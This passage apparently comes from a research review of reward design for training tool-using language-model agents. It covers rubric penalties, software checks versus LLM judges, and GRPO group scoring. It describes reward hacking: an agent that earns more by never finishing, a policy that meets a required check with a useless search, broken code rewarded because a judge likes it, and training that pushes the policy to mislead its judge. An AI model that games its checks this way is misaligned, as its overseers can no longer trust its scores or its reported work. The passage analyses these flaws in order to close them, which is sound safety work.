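With Qwen3-8B, the full method cut average risk from 52.7% to 15.9%, while the score on ordinary tool use fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. Loye and colleagues tested different weights and removed whole dimensions of the rubric, but neither test isolates the effect of the completeness gate.

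The −0.5 penalty for not finishing leaves a loophole. A finished run gets the same score for satisfying 25% of the weighted criteria, or 55% if the response has no reasoning, so an agent that expects to do worse earns more by never finishing. The baseline with a separate safety model had a similar loophole, since it gave −1 for an unsafe response and −0.5 for an unfinished one. That may have contributed to the repetitive text in its failed runs, though the study doesn't test this. Setting the penalty below the lowest score a finished run can get would close the loophole, but a large penalty also shrinks the differences between finished runs in the same GRPO group.

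### Letting software decide a veto

An agent's wording can't influence a program that checks whether the agent called a forbidden tool. RUBAS uses software for every check except whether the agent refused. The HealthCraft audit supports this choice, since nearly all the judge's verdicts that contradicted the log on safety-critical criteria were false passes.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may not achieve the same result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that propose improvements to themselves and a judge that helps decide which to accept. Of six rounds of work on the judge, four changed the content of its rubric and brought no progress. The only gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output. A failed software check can now overrule the judge's approval.

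The judge's score also has to depend on whether the response passes the software check. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes what happens when a reward adds the judge's score to the check's result. If code fails a hard check but the judge gives it 0.4, and the judge's score has a weight of 0.5, the code still gets a reward of 0.2. The paper treats any positive reward as reinforcement, but GRPO reinforces a response only if its reward is above its group's average. The danger is greatest when all eight responses in a group fail the check, because the policy then learns to write whichever broken code the judge likes best. The paper recommends setting the judge's score to zero after a failed check, or using it only to rank responses that pass.

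A policy can learn to meet the literal terms of any fixed check, so *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* goes too far in calling deterministic checks "not learnable". If a rule requires a web search, for example, the policy can satisfy it with one search for a useless phrase. Deterministic checks also can't determine whether a warning is clear or a diagnosis is reasonable. For those vetoes, a designer still depends on an AI judge, which training pushes the policy to mislead.
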